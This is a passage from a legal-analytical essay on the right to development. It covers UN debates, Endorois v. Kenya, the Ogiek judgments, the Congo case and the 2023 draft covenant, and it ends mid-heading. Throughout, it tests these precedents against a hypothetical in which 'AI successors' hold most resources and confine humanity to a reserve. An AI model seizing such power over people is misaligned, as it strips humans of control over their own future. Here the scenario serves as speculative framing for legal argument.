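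In January 2010 Egypt, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries, welcomed the task force's efforts and acknowledged progress, according to the UN Human Rights Council's record of the session. The working group took up the finished list that April, after re-electing Sengupta as its chair by acclamation, the Council reported.

The criticism became more pointed after governments and others submitted written comments. A UN Human Rights Council report includes the complaint that most of the indicators were national and that more were needed at the global level. This was partly a dispute about blame, because if most of the indicators measure a poor country's own schools, courts and budget, most of the failures will appear to be that country's fault.

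The Non-Aligned Movement then began to rework the criteria to match the articles of the 1986 declaration. The UN Human Rights Council's account of a later session describes the declaration as the only acceptable frame of reference and a binding treaty as the eventual aim. According to the Council, before delegates adopted an agenda at the 2012 session, they were still discussing whether to judge the criteria against the declaration and whether to consider the indicators at all. The working group's chair later divided its history, according to the Council's summary, into a period with Sengupta, one with the task force, and a third in which governments revised the criteria themselves.

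The long revision means that the list of indicators never became an agreed test of whether a country had fulfilled the right. It does not prove that the indicators were bad, because governments had reasons to resist any measure that might embarrass them, and rich and poor countries expected different parts of the table to do so.

### Is the right empty?

Critics of the right to development often complain both that it has no definite content and that it repeats existing rights. Peter Uvin, who writes on human rights and development aid, has made both complaints. A right with no content could not duplicate anything, but both complaints can be partly true if the only clear parts of the right are those that repeat existing rights.

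The charge of vagueness begins with the word "development". Subedi calls it a shifting concept that depends on time and place, and points out that in a wide sense every country is developing in some way. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Legal Nature of the Right to Development* (2004) likewise says that a clear understanding of the word must come first, but adds that the same is true of equality, dignity and free expression. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because courts have given those words more precise meanings by deciding cases, and far fewer courts have considered the right to development.

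A shifting concept of development may even suit an open-ended claim. If a treaty defined development as, say, longer lives and more schooling, a people that wanted something else would have no right to pursue it as development. But a stronger party can also exploit a loose definition by describing whatever it already provides as development.

The Expert Mechanism replies that the vagueness is a myth, but it relies on Article 1, so its reply mostly concerns what the right's holders are entitled to. Several of the disagreements between governments that Mussi lists are about what others owe, including whether the right obliges rich countries to give more aid and how far it requires changes to the international economic system. Sengupta and the task force likewise made it easier to tell whether people's lives had improved, but not how much a particular outsider had to contribute.

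The right can also be empty in practice. Marks (2020), in *The Human Right to Development*, observes that states tend to support the right in words but neglect its basic precepts when they plan and carry out development. Neglect by itself does not show that a right lacks content, since governments also break clear rules, but it does suggest that clearer definitions would not be enough.

Sengupta proposed an international committee to review how states carried out the right. In 2001 he thought that governments disagreed too much to begin negotiating a treaty, but that the committee could work without one. Until the committee was set up, the existing working group could take reports from non-governmental organisations and from states with grievances, and either it or the international community could invite the states and agencies concerned to respond. The committee would also assess equity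 between states, which goes beyond the declaration's call for equal opportunity within each country. It could not have compelled anyone, so its effect would have depended on whether states cared about its recommendations.

### Does it only repeat other rights?

Several delegations asked Sengupta what the right to development added to the rights that states already recognised. He conceded that the question would be fair if the right were only the sum of the others. The same question applies to the UN Economic and Social Council document, which describes the right both as self-standing and as a composite of all other rights.

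Food was one of his examples. The UN committee that monitors economic and social rights had already explained in 1999 what the right to food requires, and had recognised that it depends on a country's resources. Sengupta thought the committee should have gone further and treated food as part of an overall development programme that also covers the budget, trade and monetary policy. Otherwise a government might feed more people by damaging something else. A critic could object that this is just a competent way to carry out the right to food and does not require another right. The objection has some force. Sengupta's case is stronger where he relies on growth and on the rule against trade-offs, because someone who invoked only the right to food could not demand either.

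Arne Vandenbogaerde, a human rights scholar, has called for the right to development to be dissolved. In his view, human rights law already gives states duties towards people outside their borders, which cover the international duties that were supposed to make the right special. The UN's Special Rapporteur takes the opposite view in a report on the right's added value, stressing that many actors have duties at the same time. Neither position is enough for a claim against AI successors, because states' duties do not bind them and the right's wider group of duty-bearers has not so far included any AI system.

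Philip Alston, an international lawyer, is harder to class as an opponent. In the 1980s he proposed that the UN apply some quality control to new human rights, but Mussi cites his 1988 work in support of the view that development is now widely accepted as a right of its own. Someone can want stricter standards for new rights and still think that this one meets them.

The reserve is a case where the supposed duplication matters. Suppose the successors gave humans better food, housing and medicine every year, while the humans' own output, technology and institutions stayed the same. The residents would have little to complain about under Article 11 of the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which covers the continuous improvement of living conditions. Sengupta would still object that the improvement had no growing resource base under the residents' control and would stop when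 the gifts did.

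## Endorois v. Kenya: a people removed for a game reserve

Article 22 of the African Charter sets out the right to development. In 2003 two human rights organisations filed a complaint that tested what the article requires. They acted for the Endorois, a herding people whom Kenya had removed from the land around Lake Bogoria to create a game reserve. The complaint went to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which hears claims that states have broken the Charter. In *Centre for Minority Rights Development (Kenya) and Minority Rights Group International*, the African Commission (2009) ruled for the Endorois and made recommendations to Kenya.

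The Endorois had to live outside the game reserve, which was for wildlife, whereas humanity would live inside its fixed reserve. In both cases a stronger party decides where a people may live and what it will receive.

### The land and the promises

According to the complaint, there were about 60,000 Endorois. For centuries they had grazed cattle, goats and sheep around the lake in the rainy season and moved to a nearby forest in the dry season. The lakeside had good pasture, fresh water and salt licks that kept the animals healthy. It was also the centre of their religion, and they believed the spirits of all their dead lived in the lake.

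The Endorois had no written title to their land. Britain claimed it for the Crown but largely left them alone, and after independence in 1963 the county councils held it in trust for the people living there. The government declared the area a game reserve in November 1973 and told the Endorois they would have to leave. Many did not understand that the move was permanent and thought their herds could share the land with the wildlife. Some families stayed until 1986.

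According to the complaint, wildlife officials had promised fertile plots to 400 families, along with 25 percent of the tourist revenue and 85 percent of the jobs for the community. In 1986, about 13 years after the first evictions, 170 families received 3,150 Kenyan shillings each, then worth around £30. The community also got two cattle dips, baths for killing parasites. In 1994, President Daniel arap Moi ordered the local authority to honour the agreement on compensation and to spend 25 percent of annual income on community projects. He repeated the order a year later, but the complainants said that neither order was carried out.

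Most of the Endorois ended up on dry land at the edge of the game reserve. Elders commonly reported losing more than half of their cattle, and clean drinking water became hard to find. They could visit the lake only when the reserve's managers allowed it.

Ndahinda, in an article on the case, writes that the Endorois appealed first to politicians and then to the Kenyan courts, without success. The High Court dismissed their claim in April 2002, holding that they had lost their rights when the land became a game reserve and that the 1986 payments had met any duty the authorities owed them. It also declined to consider whether a community could hold property collectively. The African Charter helped the Endorois because it gives rights to peoples as well as individuals.

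### What each side argued

The complainants defined development as an increase in people's capacities and choices, and argued that both had shrunk for the Endorois. They said Kenya had failed to involve the community in the decision or to ensure that its well-being kept improving. They cited New Zealand as an example of proper consultation. Its government had negotiated fishing rights with Maori representatives, Maori throughout the country had debated the resulting text, and the representatives had been able to change the final settlement.

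Kenya replied that the Endorois were one clan of the larger Tugen tribe, not a separate people. The African Commission rejected this, mainly because the Endorois shared a history, culture and religion and had a tie to the land.

Kenya also argued more generally that communities in a democracy should contribute to the whole society and not care "selfishly" for their own members. It said the Endorois could vote for county councillors, and that the full council took the decisions they complained about. They were also covered by free primary education and a programme to raise the incomes of the rural poor. Kenya added that the councils spent the game reserve's revenue on local projects and that conservation benefited the whole nation. AI successors could similarly defend a well-run reserve for humans by pointing to good services, some representation and the wider purpose served by everything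 outside it.

### Two ways to violate the right

The African Commission began its analysis of Article 22 with a "two-pronged test" (paragraph 277). It treated the right to development as both a means and an end, and held that a state violates the right if it fails on either procedure (how it decides on development and carries it out) or substance (what the people gain or lose). A government that moved a village into much better houses without asking anybody would fail on procedure, and one that genuinely consulted a village about a dam but left it poorer would fail on substance.

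"Means and end" does not exactly match "procedure and substance". Participation is a means when herders tell officials where their cattle need water, but it can also be an end, because having a say is part of what people are owed. The Commission went from one pair to the other without explaining the connection. Still, its practical rule is clear that a good result does not excuse a bad procedure, or the reverse. Sengupta's rule against trading one right for another works similarly, and the Commission cited his work in this part of the decision.

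Drawing on Sengupta, the complainants also argued that development had to be equitable, non-discriminatory, participatory, accountable and transparent, with equity and choice as overarching themes. The Commission only noted this argument and did not apply the five criteria one by one. It discussed participation, choice and benefits at length but said little about accountability, so it is safer to treat the list as guidance than as five separate tests.

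The Commission used Sengupta's example of housing to show why choice matters. A state cannot arbitrarily decide that a person must live in a particular place just because houses are available there. The evictions likewise removed any choice the Endorois had about where to live. But the Commission did not regard the game reserve itself as incompatible with their development. It thought the reserve would have increased their capabilities under the right conditions, because they could have benefited from it.

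**Participation.** The Commission found that officials had presented the project as already decided, so the community could not shape the policy or its own role in the reserve. The community's representatives could not read the documents and understood property very differently from the government, so the Commission held that Kenya had to make sure they were fully informed. It did not separately address Kenya's point about elected councillors, but its finding implies that seats on a council shared with other clans were not enough.

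If this reasoning applied to AI successors, they would have a similar duty, and an agreement that human negotiators had not understood would not count. With an interpreter and a few months of meetings, the Endorois might have understood what Kenya was proposing. Humans might never understand the proposals of AI systems far more capable than they are. The Commission did not have to decide whether a project must stop in that case or whether the best available explanation is enough.

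The Commission required the community's "free, prior, and informed consent", given according to its own customs and traditions, for any project with a major impact on Endorois territory. This goes further than the 1986 declaration because it lets the community refuse a project. The declaration's "active, free and meaningful" participation can be read as requiring only consultation.

At one point the Commission referred to the consent of "all the Endorois", which might mean that one person out of 60,000 could block a project. The reference to customs suggests a more workable reading, in which the community decides in its usual way. This fits another part of the decision, which lets the Endorois settle who may assert communal rights. The Commission did not define a "major" impact or discuss what should happen if a people refused something that the rest of the country badly needed.

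The Commission relied on an Inter-American Court of Human Rights judgment about the Saramaka people of Suriname to conclude that development violates the right to development when it reduces a community's well-being. The Endorois had lost well-being and had received none of the benefits owed to them from the game reserve, so Kenya had also violated the substance of the right. The Commission held that they were entitled to an equitable share of those benefits but set no percentage. It also held that Kenya had to create conditions favourable to their development, and that the Endorois did not have to find new pasture for themselves.

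### Why food aid was not enough

Paragraph 283 is the passage most relevant to a fixed reserve. In it, the African Commission held that it was not enough for Kenya "merely to give food aid to the Endorois". The Commission said that development should empower the community, and that the community's capabilities and choices "must improve" for the right to be realized.

The decision is limited evidence of how the Commission would judge a people with excellent food, housing and medicine. The Endorois were poor, short of water and living on bad land, so food aid was plainly inadequate compensation for what they had lost. But the Commission did not fault Kenya for giving too little food. It reasoned that people must be able to do and choose more, which a larger ration would not achieve.

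A generous provider could still argue that it was expanding people's capabilities, since someone who gets a good education or a new hip can do more than before, whoever paid for it. The food aid passage therefore counts strongly against a reserve that only keeps people alive, but less strongly against one whose schools and hospitals keep improving. The objection to the second kind of reserve would have to be that its residents had no real choice about how they lived and had never consented to the arrangement.

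The Commission also thought that the Endorois needed to own the land, since a government can withdraw permission such as Kenya's offer to let them visit ceremonial sites. Ownership lets Indigenous peoples deal with a state as "active stakeholders rather than as passive beneficiaries". By this reasoning, a reserve that AI successors could shrink whenever they liked would be unacceptable, however pleasant it was. Giving humanity secure title to the reserve would remove this objection, even if the reserve never grew.

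The complainants accepted that income from the game reserve had paid for worthwhile projects, but the Commission still found a violation of Article 21, which gives peoples the right to dispose of their natural resources, because the Endorois had received neither their land nor adequate compensation. It also thought that Kenya had not proved its claim that the Endorois had benefited immensely. The case therefore does not show how the Commission would rule if a people were very well provided for and lacked only control.

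### How much improvement is enough?

The Commission required that capabilities and choices improve, but did not say by how much or for how long. It did not need to, because the Endorois were clearly worse off than before the evictions. A before-and-after comparison works well for a people that has lost something, but badly for one that stays where it is while others advance.

A community whose herd falls from 100 cattle to 45 after a project has clearly suffered a loss. But suppose the community still has 100 cattle, while the party running the project goes from 100 to 10,000. The community's well-being may not have fallen, in which case the Commission's rule against reducing it would not help. The community could ask for an equitable share of the gain, but the Commission tied benefit-sharing to the use of a people's traditional land and resources. The community would therefore have to show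 that the other party's new wealth came from something that belonged to the community.

The requirement that capabilities "must improve" could fill this gap if it applies to every people at all times, because a reserve that kept humans at a constant level would then violate it. But it may apply only to a people that a state has harmed, in which case it might only require the state to repair the damage. The sentence supports either reading, since its wording is general but it comes from a discussion of what Kenya owed the Endorois after evicting them.

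The rule that one failure is enough is also less secure than it looks, because Kenya had failed on both procedure and substance. The Commission would have found a violation even under a rule that required both failures. A clearer case would involve a people that prospered without having a say. Lawyers have still used the two-part test in later complaints. In one before the African Commission, members of the Kedong Maasai community in Kenya cite the Endorois decision and reduce it to two issues: how far a state consulted a community before a project, and whether the project benefits that community.

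### Did the land decide the case?

The Commission considered Article 22, the right to development, last, after finding that Kenya had violated the rights to religion, property, culture and natural resources. It had already remarked, when discussing property, that the lack of participation and of a reasonable share in the profits also violated the right to development. A sceptic could conclude that Article 22 added nothing of substance to a dispute about stolen land.

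The sceptic is right that much of the Commission's reasoning depends on land. The duty to obtain consent covers projects within a people's territory, and benefit-sharing compensates a people for the use of its land. If the Endorois had been tenants in Nairobi with no ancestral claim, neither duty would have applied to them in the form the Commission gave it. The passages on choice and food aid depend much less on land, because a government that moved those tenants to a distant housing estate and fed them there would still have taken away their choice.

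Humanity could rely on the land-based part of the decision if AI successors had taken over places and resources that people already owned or used. That part would be harder to apply to resources that no human had ever reached.

In its discussion of property, the Commission addressed Kenya's argument about the public good by asking whether the game reserve justified the Endorois' loss. It found the evictions disproportionate to any public need, noting that the Endorois were willing to continue the conservation work and were, in its view, best equipped to look after the area. It made no such comparison under Article 22, so it remains unclear whether a sufficiently important public purpose could ever justify limiting a people's right to development.

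Djoyou Kamga (2011) argues that the *Endorois* decision departs from the Commission's earlier cases. Abioye, in *Understanding the Rule of Law in Africa*, finds a "bottom-up approach" in the Commission's case law, in which people take part in their own development plans. This fairly describes the decision's passages on consultation and consent, though Kenya had not given the Endorois such a role.

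Boshoff (2022), in *Rethinking the premises underlying the right to development in African human rights*, questions the understanding of development behind the case law and links the current rate of planetary destruction to the idea that development means economic growth. This criticism applies only partly to the Endorois decision, because the Commission measured development by well-being, capabilities and choices. But the Commission also wanted the Endorois to share in income from tourism and mining, which gives them an interest in the growth of both. The criticism gives humanity a reason to base an open-ended claim on choosing its direction rather than on acquiring ever more resources.

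In a doctoral project at the University of Oslo, Boshoff asks whether sustainable development could become a right that peoples can claim from their states, with defined content, duties and remedies. The Endorois decision defines the duties and remedies more clearly than the content. It shows a government how to consult a people, but not how to tell when that people has developed enough.

### The remedies and Kenya's response

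The African Commission recommended that Kenya recognise the Endorois as owners of their ancestral land and return it. It also recommended that Kenya give them unrestricted access to the lake for worship and grazing, compensate them for all their losses, pay them royalties from existing economic activities and ensure they benefit from jobs in the game reserve. Officials had refused to register the Endorois Welfare Council, the community's representative body, and the Commission recommended that Kenya register it. The Commission also asked Kenya to discuss these measures with the complainants and report on its progress within three months.

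Most of these measures restore what the Endorois had lost, but royalties can rise with the income from the land, much as a fixed share of resources would rise with the total. However, the Commission set no royalty rate and recommended no continuing programme to improve the community's well-being after the land and money had been returned.

The African Union adopted the decision on 2 February 2010, according to Claridge's *Landmark ruling provides major victory to Kenya's indigenous Endorois*, a briefing for one of the organisations that brought the complaint. Adoption gave the recommendations political backing, but the Commission offered only its "good offices" to help the parties carry them out.

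In December 2025 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights (2025) found that Kenya had failed to comply with the court's decisions on the Ogiek, another people in Kenya. This is a reason to doubt that Kenya would willingly carry out mere recommendations, though the finding does not measure its compliance with those in the Endorois case.

The Endorois did win a case in Kenya's own courts, as The Standard's *Over 18, 000 survive eviction as court declares forest gazettement illegal* had reported by early February 2026. In 2016, the government had declared about 13,195 hectares in Arabal, also in Baringo County, to be a public forest. The Environment and Land Court annulled that declaration and permanently barred the government from evicting the community, protecting more than 18,000 people. It also required consultation with the Endorois, and their participation, before any decision about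 the area.

Justice Millicent Odeny's criticisms resemble the African Commission's. The minutes recorded meetings only with selected leaders, there was no evidence of how officials had invited people, and even the leaders had objected. The Endorois Welfare Council brought the petition. The judgment is based on Kenya's constitution and does not cover the game reserve, so it does not return the land around Lake Bogoria.

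## The Ogiek and Congo cases: court-ordered remedies and claims against outside powers

The Endorois won only recommendations, which nobody could make Kenya carry out, but a second Kenyan people, the Ogiek, won a legally binding judgment from the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. In an earlier case, the Democratic Republic of the Congo invoked the right to development against three foreign states whose armies occupied its eastern provinces. The Congo case is the closer parallel to a claim against AI successors because the duty fell on outsiders rather than on the people's own government.

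### The evictions from the Mau Forest

The Ogiek are a hunter-gatherer people of about 20,000, most of whom live in Kenya's Mau Forest. In October 2009 the Kenya Forestry Service gave them and other settlers 30 days to leave, saying the forest was a reserved water catchment on government land. The Ogiek had faced evictions since colonial times and had complained to officials, task forces and courts without success.

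The two organisations that had acted for the Endorois complained to the African Commission that November. The Commission told Kenya to suspend the eviction notice, got no response and took the case to the Court in 2012. The Ogiek could not have gone to the Court themselves, because Kenya has never accepted its power to hear complaints directly from individuals and private organisations.

The Court proposed a negotiated settlement in 2015, but the two sides could not agree on terms. In its judgment of 26 May 2017, *African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights v. Republic of Kenya*, the Court found that Kenya had violated the Ogiek's rights to property, religion, culture, natural resources and development, and had discriminated against them. It rejected only the claim concerning the right to life.

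### Why the conservation defence failed

Kenya argued that it had to remove the Ogiek to preserve the forest. The African Charter allows a state to limit property rights in the public interest, and the Court added that any limit must be necessary and proportionate. Kenya offered no evidence that the Ogiek were the main cause of the damage to the forest. Reports written wholly or partly by the government attributed the damage to other settlers, the government's own decisions to release forest land for settlement, and badly planned logging concessions. Kenya also conceded in its pleadings that the Ogiek could not have caused all of the damage.

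The Court accepted that conservation could in principle justify a limit on the Ogiek's cultural rights. But Kenya had to prove that the common interest it asserted had really prompted the evictions, and it could not even specify which Ogiek practices harmed the forest. Claridge and Kobei, who both took part in the case on the Ogiek's side, describe this in *Protected areas, Indigenous rights and land restitution* as the first time the Court considered how conservation relates to human and Indigenous rights.

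The defence therefore failed for lack of proof, and a state with good data on a deteriorating watershed might have won. AI successors could probably collect far better evidence than Kenya did. They would still have to show that moving people was necessary and that a less drastic measure would not have worked.

Kenya also claimed that the Ogiek no longer existed as a distinct group because they had taken up farming, kept livestock and built permanent houses. The Court replied that a "static way of life" does not define a culture, and that Kenya's own restrictions had caused some of the changes. By the same reasoning, the keepers of a fixed reserve for humans could not argue that people would lose their right to the land if they stopped living as they had when the reserve began.

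### The finding on development

On the right to development (Article 22), Kenya argued that the Commission had not identified any project that excluded the Ogiek. Kenya also said it had consulted their elected representatives, and cited its national development plan and several task forces that had taken the public's views into account. The Commission answered that a plan on paper did not show that Kenya had protected the right in practice.

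The Court dealt with the issue in a few sentences. It accepted that a group within a state can hold the right, and found a violation for three reasons. Kenya had repeatedly evicted the Ogiek without effective consultation. The evictions had harmed their economic, social and cultural development. The Ogiek had played no active part in shaping the health, housing and other programmes that affected them. These reasons cover both process and outcome, but the Court did not adopt the Commission's two-part test from *Endorois* or explain whether either failure alone would have been enough.

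The third reason is the most useful to people on a well-supplied reserve, because it applies even where nobody has lost any land. The Court based it on Article 23 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which also entitles these peoples to run such programmes through their own institutions "as far as possible". Suppose AI successors ran every hospital on the reserve and cured more patients than human doctors could. By analogy, the successors would still have to let people help decide what the hospitals do, and leave the management to human institutions where feasible. The Court did not explain how much involvement is enough.

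### What the Court ordered in 2022

In 2017 the Court postponed its ruling on remedies. It also held that Indigenous land rights do not necessarily include full ownership, including the right to sell. *African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights v Kenya (reparations)* (2022) records how Kenya used this holding to argue that access to the forest would be adequate restitution and that granting title was "totally unnecessary".

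The Court disagreed. According to AfricanLII (2022), a legal information service, it held that "mere access to land is inadequate" and that Kenya had to recognise the Ogiek's collective title. The African Commission had taken the same view of the Endorois' land, but could only recommend that Kenya act on it.

The Commission had asked for US$297,104,578, which Kenya dismissed as speculative. The Court awarded 57.85 million Kenyan shillings for material losses and 100 million for moral harm, such as suffering and disrupted lives. AfricanLII puts the second sum at about US$850,000. At that rate, the total award was roughly US$1.3 million, less than half a percent of the claim. Split equally, the award would come to about 7,900 shillings for each Ogiek.

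The African Court ordered Kenya to set up a community development fund within 12 months to hold all the compensation, rather than paying it to individuals, and to create a committee to manage the fund. The order does not require Kenya to add money later, so the fund is closer to a fixed reserve than to a share that grows with the economy.

The order on existing leases and concessions could bring the Ogiek more money. Kenya must start talks between the Ogiek and whoever holds rights over their ancestral land, such as a logging company. The parties may agree that the company can stay if it pays rent or royalties or shares its benefits. If they cannot agree, Kenya must compensate the company and return the land to the Ogiek, which gives them some bargaining power. A settlement with AI successors could include the same kind of rule, so that failed negotiations would not automatically favour the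 stronger party.

The Commission had asked for the Ogiek to have a right to be consulted or to give or withhold free, prior and informed consent. The Court ordered effective consultation, in accordance with Ogiek customs, on all development, conservation and investment projects on their land, but its order does not mention consent. The Endorois ruling was therefore stronger on this point. The Court refused to order a public apology or a monument.

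### What Kenya had done by December 2025

The Court held a hearing on compliance in June 2025 and ruled on 4 December. The African Court found that Kenya had not fully carried out any of the main orders:

| Order of June 2022 | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Pay 157.85 million shillings | Kenya had not paid |
| Map the ancestral land and grant collective title | Kenya had granted no title and had no clear plan for doing so |
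| Start talks over existing leases and concessions | Kenya had not begun to identify them |
| Fully recognise the Ogiek as an Indigenous people within one year | Partial: the 2019 census had counted them separately |
| Consult the Ogiek on projects and on the reparations | Kenya had made some attempts, which fell short of the standard |
| Set up the development fund and its committee within 12 months | Neither existed |
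| Publish the judgments within six months | Kenya had published neither |
| Report to the Court within 12 months | Kenya reported nearly two years late |

Kenya said it was doing its best and cited a lack of money, a change of government, the claims of other communities in the forest and disagreements among the Ogiek about who represented them. Some of these difficulties are real, and the Court accepted that titling land takes time. But publishing two judgments costs little, so a lack of money cannot explain Kenya's failure to publish them. A Kenyan human rights organisation had already printed the orders in a national newspaper in March 2024.

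One step Kenya did report would have undone part of the judgment. Its National Land Commission had recommended that the forest service consider giving the Ogiek licences or permits to use the forest. These would have given them access without title, which the Court had already found inadequate.

The African Commission also alleged that in November 2023 armed forest and wildlife guards burned houses and schools and evicted more than 700 Ogiek. The Court noted that Kenya had not contested the Commission's claims that it was undermining the judgment, but declined to issue an emergency order, reasoning that one would be unnecessary if Kenya obeyed the existing orders. It told Kenya to stop undermining the judgments and to report again within six months of receiving the new order, by about mid-2026.

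### A claim against three foreign armies

In March 1999 the African Commission received a complaint from the Congolese government against Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda. The Commission's 2003 decision in *Democratic Republic of Congo / Burundi, Rwanda, Uganda* was its first ruling on a complaint by one state against others. The three countries' troops and the rebels they supported controlled much of eastern Congo, although Congo is far larger than the three countries put together.

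Congo accused the three armies of massacres, rapes, deportations and systematic looting. By its estimate, $100 million worth of gold went to Rwanda in the last three months of 1998 and $70 million from coffee went to Uganda. Congo said the two countries had also taken over collecting taxes and customs duties. It said foreign forces besieging a hydroelectric dam had cut off electricity to hospitals, and patients had died.

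Rwanda and Uganda admitted that their troops were in Congo and said they needed to stop hostile armed groups there. Uganda added that Congo had originally invited its forces in, and it denied any part in illegal exploitation. The Commission held that the three states could better protect their interests from within their own territory, and that the occupation violated the Congolese peoples' right to self-determination. AI successors might say that they had to station forces on a human reserve to prevent sabotage. Under the Commission's reasoning, they would have to guard against sabotage from outside the reserve.

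The African Commission found two violations of the right to development. It regarded the mass burials of massacre victims as a reckless violation of the right to cultural development. It also held that the three states, by depriving the Congolese people of control over their natural wealth, had violated the people's right to economic, social and cultural development and the general duty of states to ensure that right.

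A foreign state can therefore violate Article 22 by what it does to another country's people. This is an important step for humanity's claim, but the Commission enforced only a limited duty. The three states had invaded the Congo and taken things from it. The Commission did not have to decide whether they would have owed the Congolese anything if they had stayed at home and grown richer, which is the situation a peaceful reserve would create.

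The ruling is also weaker evidence than a fully argued case, because Burundi never took part and Rwanda did not defend itself on the substance. The Commission therefore treated both as having admitted the allegations. It also found Uganda liable, although Uganda had filed a defence.

### What Article 22 added

Very little in the Congo decision would change without the right to development in Article 22. The Commission based the economic violation on the loss of natural resources, which Article 21 already covers. It had also condemned the occupation separately, so the three states would still have had to withdraw. The finding on burials did not depend on resources, but the Commission had another basis for it in the Geneva Conventions' rules on respect for the dead.

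In the Ogiek case, the right to property would support the return of the land and most of the compensation. Article 22 contributed more to the duty to consult, especially on projects that take nobody's land, and was also the basis for the finding on health and housing programmes. But in 2022 the Court did not order Kenya to let the Ogiek run those programmes, although the Commission had requested health, education and social services for them. The development fund was the nearest equivalent, and it was to hold money the Court had awarded for past harm.

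Both peoples had lost land or resources, so neither tribunal needed to rely on the right to development alone. People who had lost nothing and only wanted room to grow therefore could not cite either case as a direct precedent, though this does not prove that the right would fail by itself.

### Orders and obedience

The African Court has more authority than the Commission. States that accept its jurisdiction promise to comply with its judgments and guarantee that they are carried out. The Court can also set deadlines, summon a state to a hearing and report its noncompliance to the African Union's assembly of heads of state. But the African Union's Executive Council, made up of member states' ministers, monitors compliance, and the Court cannot seize a government's money or register land titles itself. More than three years after the 2022 judgment, the Ogiek had received neither the title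 nor the compensation.

In the Congo case, the African Commission urged the three states to withdraw their troops immediately but noted "with satisfaction" that they had already left, so the decision cannot have caused the withdrawal. The Commission also recommended reparations but did not set an amount.

Congo had more success suing Uganda at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. The court ruled against Uganda in 2005 and in February 2022 ordered it to pay $325 million. Uganda paid the first of five yearly instalments that September. The judges relied mainly on the law governing the use of force and military occupation, so the award is not a victory for the right to development, but it does show that a state will sometimes pay a large sum to a country it has wronged. Uganda, however, depends on foreign lenders and trading partners, who can penalize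 it for refusing to pay. AI successors that held most of the world's resources might not depend on anyone in that way.

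## The 2023 draft covenant and the duties of richer states

The Congo case left open what a rich country owes a poorer people it has not harmed. Developing countries have asked for aid, technology and reforms to world trade and finance, and many want a treaty on the subject. Rich countries generally accept that states should cooperate in good faith, but they want to decide for themselves what that involves. AI successors that had never harmed anyone could take the same position towards people on a reserve.

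The *Draft international covenant on the right to development* (Akram, 2023) deals with this dispute in much more detail than the 1986 declaration. Akram, who chaired the UN working group on the right, presented the draft treaty's preamble and 39 articles on the group's behalf. Governments have not adopted it, so it is not legally binding.

### What each side wants

The Non-Aligned Movement wants governments to negotiate and adopt the covenant. Cuba introduced a resolution on the movement's behalf in November 2024. It conceded that the negotiations would "doubtless be a complex process" but said the movement was determined to make them succeed "for the benefit of generations today and to come" (Global Policy UN Watch, *UNGA Third Committee adopts resolution on Right to Development*, 2024).

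In September 2026, Egypt's prime minister, Mostafa Madbouly, called for a fairer economic and financial order that would relieve debt and support technology transfer, the Egyptian news site El Balad reported. He also wanted states to stop imposing unilateral coercive measures.

China takes a similar view. Its representative, Sun Lei, told the same meeting that all countries have an equal right to pursue development and improve their people's living standards. He asked governments to make progress on a convention and to oppose unilateral sanctions and additional tariffs, according to Zhang (2026) in *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

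António Costa, who chairs the European Council of EU leaders, said development was about people's rights, dignity, freedom and "their ability to shape their own future". He wanted as much emphasis on democracy, the rule of law and human rights as on sustainable development. He also called for a more just multilateral system, but Zhang quotes nothing from him about a treaty. Unlike Sun, who spoke of a right that countries hold, Costa spoke of persons. A government could do everything Costa asked for at home without sending any money abroad.

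The United States has opposed the right more consistently than any other country. It cast the only vote against the 1986 declaration and voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on the right in 2008 and 2024. In 2014, its delegation to the Human Rights Council was still citing "long-standing concerns".

Chile abstained in 2024, as did Canada, Germany, Mexico and Norway. On the day of the committee vote, Chile also abstained on a resolution about a "democratic and equitable international order", which 55 countries opposed. The United Nations' *Third Committee Approves 11 Draft Resolutions, Including Texts on Right to Food* lists seven other abstainers on that resolution, five of them Latin American. Chile may accept much of the developing countries' complaint but not their remedies, though this is only a guess, since an abstention doesn't show a country's reasons.

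Mussi also describes a less obvious disagreement over whether the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development complements the right to development or replaces it. The Agenda is a set of political goals that no court can enforce. If it replaced the right, rich countries could discuss clean water and schools with poorer countries without conceding that they owed those countries anything.

### How experts wrote the draft

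In 2007 the Human Rights Council agreed on a programme of work to raise the right to development to the same level as all other human rights. It took the first formal steps towards a treaty in 2018 and 2019. Five experts, from Belgium, India, Jamaica, the Philippines and Senegal, then drafted successive versions for governments to comment on, and adopted the final wording on 22 May 2023.

Akram changed the title from "convention" to "covenant", although the experts disagreed about this. He acknowledges that the two words have the same legal effect, but he preferred "covenant" because it would put the right on the same footing as the rights in the two Covenants of 1966.

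The experts and Akram settled the text, so it is weak evidence of what governments would accept. Akram recommended that the Council send it to the General Assembly, which could call a conference to conclude a binding treaty. The Council submitted it to the Assembly for "discussion, negotiation and subsequent adoption", according to Cuba's statement, which Third World Network, an advocacy organisation, also reported.

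### What the draft does to the right itself

Article 4(1) closely follows the 1986 definition but adds civil and environmental development to the four kinds in the declaration. Article 4(2) makes a bigger change by giving individuals and peoples direct rights to participation and a fair distribution of benefits, which the declaration treats as features of the national policies that states must make.

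The declaration gave states a "right and duty" to make development policy, which allowed them to claim the right for themselves, but Article 8(5) of the draft lets them exercise it only "on behalf of the rights holders". Mussi reads this as a right that a state asserts against other states for its own people. The draft still has no test of whether a government represents its people, although Article 8(4) requires popular participation in making, adopting and carrying out development laws and policies.

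The draft covenant gives "constant improvement" less weight than the declaration does. Article 2(3) of the declaration makes it the aim of national policy, while the draft mentions it only in the preamble, which describes development as a process with that aim. Article 8(5) of the draft instead requires policies to aim at the full realization of the right to development, and Article 12(1) requires measures to enhance that right progressively.

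A lawyer could still use the phrase, since a treaty's preamble is part of the context for interpreting it. If "development" in Article 4 means a process that aims at constant improvement, then people are entitled to take part in that process and enjoy it. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on reading the preamble into Article 4, so the declaration's article would better support a claim by humanity based on rising welfare.

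The draft is stronger on limits to a people's right to development. The Endorois decision left open whether an important public purpose could justify such limits, but Article 20 of the draft prohibits any that do not result directly from a lawful limit on another human right. For example, a government could close a road during an epidemic, because the law already allows it to limit freedom of movement for public health, but it could not justify keeping a community poor by claiming that the nation needed it.

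### Respect, protect and fulfil

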